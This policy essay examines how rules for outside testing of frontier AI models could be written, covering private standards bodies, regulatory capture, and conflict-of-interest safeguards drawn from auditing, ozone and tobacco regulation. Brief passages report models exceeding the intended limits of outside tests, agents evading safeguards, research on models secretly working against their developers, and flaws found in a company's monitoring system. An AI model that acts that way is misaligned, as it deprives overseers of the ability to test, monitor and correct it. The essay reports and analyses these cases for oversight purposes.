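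In July 2026 there was also a political argument for an industry-funded body. The Trump administration opposed licensing AI models, and Kahn thought such a body might be the most it would accept. Even David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred such a body to direct government control. The argument lost force when the draft order stalled, leaving the weaker claim that a body without a supervisor is better than none.

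FINRA's critics doubt that an industry can police itself even with a supervisor. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring brokers over investors, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it (Kahn). SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but its count used public records that others can check. These failures occurred despite a board with a public majority and SEC oversight, so a body with neither would need some other protection. Congress largely gave up on self-regulation for the auditors of public companies in 2002 and created a separate oversight board, the PCAOB.

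Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, but did not dispute the need for rules (The Straits Times). A fixed testing period burdens a small company proportionately more than a large one. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect many small companies, though that depends on who sets the threshold. Government supervision would help here too, since the SEC must consider a FINRA rule's effect on competition.

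Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the EU code of practice, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a clear timetable for making them compulsory, along with independent audits. NERC's history supports him. Electricity companies founded its predecessor in 1968, after a major blackout, and relied on voluntary standards for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated the voluntary rules. The decades of voluntary work had given the government an experienced organisation and usable texts, but it took the 2003 blackout to get Congress to provide for compulsory standards, which it did in 2005. The first took effect in 2007.

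Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed avoiding the wait with a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block model releases from the day it starts work (Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026)). Anthropic is nevertheless helping to plan the private authority. A company can prefer an agency and still join a private body while Congress does nothing. The danger is that politicians will treat the private body as a reason to delay further. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution (李).

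Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American private body's standards, and suggest reserving seats on it for allied governments and public interest organisations. If access to the US market depended on passing the body's tests, foreign developers might follow its standards anyway, much as many countries rely on US decisions about medicines. But that incentive would not apply to a model that a government built for its own military (Kahn).

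### The sample clause in a private body

At a body like FINRA, a safety organisation could not put the sample clause on the agenda itself. It would need to persuade the staff or a governor to propose it, or petition the government supervisor. If the body proposed the clause, the organisation could submit evidence supporting it, and the supervisor would have to approve or reject the clause by a deadline.

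At a body like NERC, the organisation could request the standard directly and would get written reasons if the committee refused. A team drafting the standard might add an exception for minor updates. In the invented ballot, that exception could win over the four extra deployers whose votes the clause needs, if they were worried about delays to routine improvements.

The planned Standards Authority could settle who counts as "qualified", because it is supposed to certify auditors. The 20 working days would be harder to secure, because Hassabis proposed a period of "up to" 30 days, although Kahn reported it as "at least" 30 days. Twenty working days are normally 28 calendar days, so they would fit within 30, but under Hassabis's wording a developer could hand over a model five days before release and still comply. A safety organisation would therefore want to change "up to" before the authority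 adopted the wording.

Appia could turn the clause into a question for assessors about whether an outside evaluator had access to the model at least 20 working days before release. A deployer could then ask for the answer before buying the model. Under the White House accord, a company could write this minimum period into its contract with its auditor, if the auditor's work included testing new models. The Dumfries House Principles have no obvious place for such a minimum.

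## How commercial interests enter a draft

A developer that helps write a rule on outside testing will have to undergo the tests, and an evaluator that helps write it may earn fees for carrying them out. Both have a conflict of interest, a financial or career stake that could bias their judgement on the text. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules towards its own interest and away from the public's.

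### Interviews on regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), set two conditions for capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and it must do so because industry influenced policymakers. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and other non-profits, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. They most often chose these six:

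| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and meeting policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers whose work policymakers use | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
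| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The numbers are counts of interviews in which experts treated a channel as important. They do not measure how much any channel changed a law, and the list may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep competitors out.

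Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead of interviews. They described 27 ways of capturing regulation and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The most common types were attempts to influence the debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and attempts to get around existing laws. Articles contain only what journalists find out, so they probably underrepresent private meetings. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Still, both studies suggest that much of the influence comes before anyone debates specific wording.

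### From the agenda to the signature

Wei's interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Other interviewees said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone else involved. Developers can also call meetings themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests by two outside partners, and it began to bring evaluators, government institutes and other developers together to discuss how to run such tests. The subject deserves a meeting, but if the discussion is about how evaluators should control their tests, participants may never discuss how much time developers should give evaluators.

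A company can supply the first wording of a rule or standard by publishing its own policy. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in September 2023. The EU code and the Illinois law now require the developers they cover to have a written safety framework. Some of Wei's interviewees worried that company policies set the agenda for regulation, though Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends ways to design outside evaluations and hopes to inform emerging standards. Starting from the playbook would save a committee time, but the draft would begin with a developer's view of what evaluators need.

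Control of technical information is harder to observe, because the most useful information is often unpublished. Wei's interviewees cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing after its agents evaded safeguards. The letter does not establish that the reports were accurate.

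*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society cited 2.3 times as many, although earlier researchers had warned that companies might overwhelm officials with technical material. Thirty-eight commenters produced more than half of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations and ten companies, so self-citation was not particular to business.

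These results are evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, Tran and colleagues could not count any cases where a developer described its own test results without citing anything or shared them in a private meeting.

Companies also influence drafts less directly, through funding. University researchers often need a developer's money or computing power to study large models, so they have a reason to choose questions that interest the developer. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff may be protecting their funders or recognising unworkable proposals.

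Companies can also gain influence over a draft by hiring people from government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This connection does not show that the aide secured the extra seat. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected more of them once governments had rules to enforce.

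Finally, a company can threaten to stay out. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. The threat is stronger when a text is voluntary, and the chairs of the EU code knew this when they met developers in separate workshops.

### What developers gain

Developers benefit from rules they already meet. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, which would cost it little and force competitors to catch up. This resembles the economist George Stigler's account of capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep others out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the theory to AI and warns that lawmakers seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested".

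There are good objections to the concern that AI companies will shape rules to block competitors. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology industry has rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades, and many other groups could try to sway an AI regulator, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed the use of AI policy against competitors. One thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost billions of dollars.

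That last argument has weakened as open-weight models have improved. Their developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters, so others can run and modify the models themselves, often at lower cost. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many of the open-weight models come from China, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about them.

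Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, believes many of the AI companies' safety concerns are genuine. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, also sees mixed motives, and finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

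A sincere concern can also serve a business. American developers would profit from delays to their rivals, but there is a real case for testing open-weight models carefully before release, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware she was not persuaded that removing safeguards helps security research enough to justify the risk.

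Companies that oppose regulation have commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies train models, and Meta would avoid compliance costs. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because the investors and companies making them are trying to avoid rules for themselves. A rule's effects on safety and competition matter more to the public than either camp's motives.

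### What auditors and other evaluators gain

Evaluators that charge for their work would gain customers from the sample clause. But they also depend on developers for access to models and sometimes for fees, so they have a reason not to offend the companies they test. An evaluator may therefore ask lawmakers to require demanding audits and then carry them out leniently.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some outside consultants but had not made payment conditional on their findings. Under such terms, consultants are paid whatever they find, but they have no guarantee of another contract.

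Apollo Research studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. It tests developers' models, advises governments and sells a tool called Watcher that monitors AI agents, according to its *About Apollo*. If Apollo recommended a rule that required such monitoring, the rule would enlarge the market for its own product.

Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it had raised money from investors, would continue to fund part of its work through philanthropy, and intended to "build out and shape" the market for AI safety. It reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. It has filled one, and the other will exist only once the board grows. These directors could resist a purely commercial decision,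 but Apollo would still need revenue and access.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and said these would also support its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

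| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Investors, its business and some philanthropy |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Donations |
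| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Findings, except results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | It is a non-profit |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Venture capital |

These organizations depend on their funders in different ways. METR says it did not accept payment from developers for past evaluations, although it did accept free model access and computing credits. Transluce has no shareholders to satisfy, but a non-profit can still rely on a few large donors. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, discusses a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

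OpenAI and each assessor had to agree on the scope, so OpenAI could refuse to let an assessor examine an area. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work is narrower. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine has its own conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

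The terms of publication are better than in an earlier trial, in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The summary still disclosed serious flaws, so the restrictions did not stop the evaluators from criticising the company.

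In Apollo Research's new programme with OpenAI, OpenAI may not remove Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

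Critics think the programme breaks Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. The three may resent the company, but they also have inside knowledge of its negotiations with evaluators.

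Thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In December, Nightingale researchers warned that limits on its access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. The risk of leaks to competitors justifies controls on what assessors take out of the building, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees they meet.

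Evaluators who share an office and a social life with a company's employees may find it harder to criticise them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares her concern but told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people.

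In Financial Express, a start-up investor compares such arrangements to a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings they may publish. The comparison only partly fits OpenAI, which chose the investigators but gave up the right to suppress Apollo's findings for being unfavourable.

The terms of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements could matter well beyond the company, because OpenAI wants to use the experience to help establish best practice across the industry. If a standards committee later writes rules for embedded evaluation, the agreements will be an obvious model. The committee will probably consult the assessors, among other experts, and they may still need OpenAI's permission for their next project.

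### The UK's assurance consortium

In the United Kingdom, businesses that check AI systems may help write the standards for their own profession. The government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes the consortium's aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption.

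A government roadmap from 2025 proposed that such a group prepare a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and certification. Assurance providers know which skills the work requires, so it would be difficult to write a useful framework without them. But they would also help decide who may compete with them. They could set requirements low enough for every existing provider to meet, or demand years of experience that a capable new firm cannot have.

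The government also has an interest, because it wants the assurance industry to grow. A consortium with that aim may find it easier to recommend more audits than to conclude that some are not worth buying.

### Safety organisations and their donors

Some donors to safety organisations have invested in companies that develop frontier models. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, also invested in Anthropic.

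Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not predict the institute's positions very well. A critic could point out that Anthropic received the highest grade in the institute's 2025 safety index, although that grade was only a C+. But in the same year the institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and such a ban would damage Anthropic's business.

Donors can also influence an organisation through their beliefs. Staff at a safety organisation whose main donor thinks that AI could cause human extinction may lose funding if they conclude that the risk is small. They may also give less attention to discrimination or labour conditions. Their drafts could be biased even if nobody involved owned shares in an AI company.

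### From an interest to a bad rule

A drafter's interest in a rule does not prove that the rule is bad. An argument for that conclusion needs four premises, each with its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter gains or loses from the wording | Contracts, shareholdings or estimates of compliance costs | Other versions would affect the drafter equally |
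| This stake changes what the drafter proposes | The drafter argues differently in private, or changes its position when its business changes | Experts without the stake propose the same wording |
| The proposal changes the final text | Dated submissions, successive drafts and officials' reasons | Officials had already planned the change |
| The change makes the rule worse for the public | More accidents, less competition or higher costs without more safety | Better results than under the alternative |

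The first premise is usually easy to support. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence for the second, reporting that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The third is harder to support because several groups often ask for the same change. Tran and colleagues note that a rule that matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

The fourth premise also requires a view of what the public needs. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Experts could therefore disagree about whether a rule that makes models safer and reduces competition is a success or a case of capture.

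Suppose an association of evaluators, whose members charge by the day, proposes a clause that gives evaluators 20 days to test a model. The members would earn more from 20 days than from ten. It is less certain that they proposed the clause for the money, because evaluators that do not charge developers also want more time. If the clause became law in the association's wording, comparing what evaluators found on different days would help to show whether the public benefits from the longer period. If they rarely found anything new after the tenth day, the second half of the period would mainly benefit the evaluators. If they regularly found dangerous flaws on the fifteenth day, the public would have a good reason to keep the clause, even though the association's members profit from it.

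## Rules for managing conflicts of interest

When the best-informed people also have money at stake, rule-makers have four main safeguards. They can require experts to declare their interests, limit the seats any one group holds, give outsiders control of the decision, or exclude the industry altogether. Stricter safeguards reduce the industry's influence more, but they usually also deprive rule-makers of more of its knowledge.

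### Disclosure and recusal on the ozone panel

States phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel tells governments which substitutes work and what they cost. Companies that make or use the chemicals have much of this knowledge, so the panel and its technical committees include industry experts.

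States nominate the panel's roughly 20 members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from employers or governments. The current conflict rules date from 2012 and appear in UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme):

1. Members declare relevant jobs, shares, patents and research grants every year, and say who pays for their participation. They must report important changes within 30 days.
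2. Members may withhold confidential information, such as a company's trade secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
3. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage.
4. A member with a conflict steps aside from the affected work, which is known as recusal. This can mean missing both the discussion and the decision, or only the decision.
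5. If the member disagrees and consultation fails, the rest of the panel can impose recusal by a three-quarters vote. On a technical committee the co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to the panel.

A recused member may still answer colleagues' questions. On an AI committee, a developer's engineer could therefore explain how long it takes to set up access for evaluators, then leave before the others choose the wording.

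The panel tolerates close ties to industry as long as members declare them. According to the 2026 declarations in UNEP's *Refrigeration TOC Members*, the refrigeration committee includes a product manager at the equipment maker Johnson Controls and an adviser to the Indian manufacturer Blue Star who owns shares in Blue Star and one other company. Two trade associations pay one co-chair's travel costs. A senior expert listed in UNEP's *TEAP Members* advises companies and trade associations on the possible effects of future regulations. Governments can consider these declarations when judging the panel's advice, but the form doesn't record which members recused themselves from which decisions.

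The hardest test came with methyl bromide, a pesticide. Rich countries could keep using it after the phase-out only where states agreed that the use was critical, and a technical committee assessed the requests. A 2004 review by UNEP describes a rule that anyone who had helped to prepare a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the outcome, had to withdraw from all discussion of it. That year US officials called the committee's conclusions "arbitrary". PANNA, which campaigns against pesticides, reported that an observer from an American environmental group thought the committee had held to its position.

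Governments were less firm. Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006) reports that in 2006 they allowed the United States 5,900 tons of methyl bromide for 2008, not far below the 7,100 it wanted, although the committee had recommended a larger cut. Both accounts come from campaigners, but they suggest that pressure for exemptions worked better on governments than on the experts.

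The ozone panel also benefited from a divided industry, because some chemical companies supported the phase-out in the expectation of selling the substitutes. An AI developer gains no comparable new product from a rule that delays its releases.

Disclosure has gaps even when everyone is honest. The ozone rules don't cover interests that may arise in the future, so a member who hopes for a job with a manufacturer has nothing to declare until applying for it. Under the rules, a strong opinion is also explicitly not a conflict. UNEP's *Draft decision on the terms of reference, code of conduct* (2012) shows that negotiators considered describing it as a possible conflict, but they dropped the idea. The final rule allows the inclusion of people with firm views on both sides. On an AI panel, it would also mean that an expert's belief about extinction risk did not count as a conflict, even if the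 expert's main donor shared it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Experts on a committee, unlike the volunteers, can question each other, but they cannot tell from a declaration alone how far to correct for a colleague's interest.

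Recusal at least removes the person with the conflict from the decision. In 2024, states meeting under the Convention on Biological Diversity added a recusal pledge to the disclosure form for their experts.

### Balance limits on American standards committees

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits other organisations to write national standards. Under its procedures, the *Essential Requirements*, these organisations must seek a balance of interests on the committees that approve a standard. The traditional test is that no interest category holds more than one-third of the seats if the standard concerns safety, or a majority if it does not. The usual categories are producers, users and people with a general interest.

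The cap is somewhat flexible. A committee that does not meet it must try to recruit members from the missing groups, and ANSI can approve a different definition of balance. ANSI also forbids any interest from dominating the process, but it checks for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

Capping an industry at one-third of a committee's seats can still leave it close to a veto. Suppose a committee of 12 has four developers, the most the cap allows, and needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a standard. If the developers all vote no, the other eight members must all vote yes. A consultant who works for developers but sits in the general-interest category could then block the standard by also voting no, because seven votes out of 12 are only 58%.

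Companies can also wait for a vote that the cap does not cover. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities adopt as law. An expert panel had approved the proposal, but members still had to vote on it at the association's annual meeting. Steel pipe producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. One producer's recruits included a sales director's wife. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this producer could be liable under competition law, even though the recruits had broken none of the association's rules.

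The number of seats matters less when one person controls an important step. In another case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1982, a manufacturer's vice-president was also vice-chairman of an engineering society's subcommittee on boiler safety. He helped write a question to the society about a competitor's device, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote the answer. The manufacturer's salespeople then used that answer to claim the device was unsafe. The Court held the society liable. A rule on recusal might have prevented this, unlike a rule about seats.

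The electricity standards body NERC limits the weight of each group's votes rather than the number of seats it holds, but this approach also depends on putting voters in the right category.

### Outsider control of company auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely policed themselves, with firms reviewing each other's work. Then the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Andersen had reason to fear losing both contracts if it objected to Enron's accounts.

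The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that registers and inspects the auditors of public companies, writes their standards and can punish them. The law limits the profession's influence in several ways:

- **Board.** Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members work full-time and cannot take money from accounting firms, apart from fixed payments such as pensions.
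- **Appointment.** The SEC chooses the members and must approve the board's budget and standards.
- **Funding.** Public companies pay a compulsory levy based mainly on their market value, and brokers have also contributed since 2010. The board doesn't have to please the firms it inspects to keep its income.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In its 2023 inspections, its staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These percentages probably overstate the problem across the market, because inspectors choose many audits for their high risk, but they show that the board is willing to criticise the profession.

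Inspections also seem to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses and doubts about a client's survival. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than the board's own account of its work.

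Outsiders on the board cannot stop a firm from influencing the staff. From 2015, former board employees hired by the accounting firm KPMG helped it obtain secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and KPMG then revised some of its audit files. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

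The levy also left one conflict in place. It pays for the overseer, while each company still pays its own auditor.

### A similar body for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who break the rules.

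| | PCAOB | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Five members, exactly two with an accounting licence now or in the past | "Significant representation" from outside the AI and auditing industries |
| Appointments | The SEC | Possibly several governments, which could also remove members |
| Funding of the body | Levy on public companies and brokers | Diverse sources, not yet specified |
| Approval of standards | The SEC | Government |
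| Entry to the profession | Firms register with the board | Tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity |
| Payment for each audit | The audited company | Undecided |

The proposal's wording on board membership is its weakest part. Four outsiders on a board of nine could count as significant representation, yet the two industries could outvote them. The PCAOB's fixed number is much harder to evade. The proposal does better on political control, because no single government could replace the whole board if several appointed its members, though those governments would first have to agree to share that power.

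The accreditation scheme has to deal with a shortage of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation carry out limited technical tasks, and would train academics to join audits. Their conflict rules make similar allowances:

- A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer under audit. Other members of the team could, if they disclosed it.
- Staff would observe a cooling-off period when moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction. If this excluded too many people, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.
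- Firms would separate auditing from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may need a higher one.
- Payment could not depend on the result.

Under these rules, a lead auditor who owns no shares could still act as a front for a subcontractor who does. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

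Audit fees could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy rather than from developers. Brundage and colleagues did not choose between these options, because there was little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. They considered insurers and regulators especially promising. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

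The paper's 48 authors have interests of their own. Five work for AVERI, the non-profit led by Brundage that promotes frontier AI auditing. Six work for the evaluators METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, and one for the product-testing company UL Solutions. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit if insurers began to pay for audits. None of the 48 lists a developer as an employer. According to the paper, being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

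Some recommendations would help these employers, such as requiring audits in government purchasing and protecting careful auditors from lawsuits. Others would cost audit firms money, including the limits on consulting and on revenue from one client, so the proposal was probably not designed only to enlarge the market. Evidence from outside the group that audits reduce accidents is still needed, especially before a legislature makes audits compulsory.

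### Independence rules for the EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act's scientific panel has stricter rules than the PCAOB because it excludes people tied to the regulated industry. Article 68 requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The Commission's March 2025 rules allow up to 60 experts on the panel.

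A ban on ties to "any provider" covers far more than frontier developers, since thousands of companies sell AI systems. Yet the condition does not mention auditors or donors, and the rule for the chairs of the EU code does not mention donors either. It is harder to say whether a university grant from a developer counts as a tie, because that depends on how strictly the Commission applies the condition. If the Commission excluded everyone whose laboratory had received such a grant, it would lose many of the people who know how to test large models.

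### Exclusion under the tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty has been in force since 2005. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Guidelines that the member states adopted in 2008 explain how. They start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, and advise governments to:

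- meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and as openly as possible
- keep its employees off bodies that set or carry out health policy
- refuse draft laws and policies that the industry wrote or helped to write
- reject partnerships and voluntary industry codes as substitutes for law
- make companies provide information on matters such as production, marketing and lobbying.

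States have applied the principle to organisations that take tobacco money as well as to tobacco companies. In 2014 they refused to admit Interpol, the international police organisation, as an observer at the treaty's meetings. Interpol had agreed to accept €15 million from Philip Morris International to fight illegal trade.

National practice varies much more. A 2003 Philippine law, for instance, gives the tobacco industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control. Companies have also sought influence by other means. Internal documents that Reuters published in 2017 showed that Philip Morris International wanted more treaty delegates from ministries other than health, which it expected to be friendlier. That year the company also promised about $80 million a year to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and the World Health Organization advised governments not to work with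 the foundation.

It is hard to say how much Article 5.3 has reduced smoking, because countries adopted it along with taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. Its clearest achievement is giving officials a reason to refuse a meeting or a ready-made bill.

### Whether the tobacco model fits AI

One argument for treating AI developers like tobacco companies is that a developer gains from releasing a model early, while much of the damage from an attack or accident would fall on other people. Developers also fund researchers, publish model policies and offer voluntary commitments, much as tobacco companies did. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how the two industries funded academic research. For people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the conflict between building it and public safety is extreme.

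Tobacco kills up to half of the users who do not quit, even when they use it as the maker intends, so health ministries want people to stop buying it. Most AI rules instead aim to make models safer to use, and developers share some of that aim. For example, a developer and the public both lose if criminals steal a model. Their interests diverge more on how long to delay a release. An irreconcilable conflict may therefore exist over one clause of a rule but not another.

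AI rule-writers also depend more on developers for information than tobacco rule-writers did on manufacturers. Doctors could show that smoking causes cancer by following smokers, without the manufacturers' help, but outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer grants access. Tobacco companies still had important information, and they hid their own research findings for decades. The need for a company's information is a good reason to require the company to disclose it, as the tobacco guidelines do, but a poor reason to let the company write the rule.

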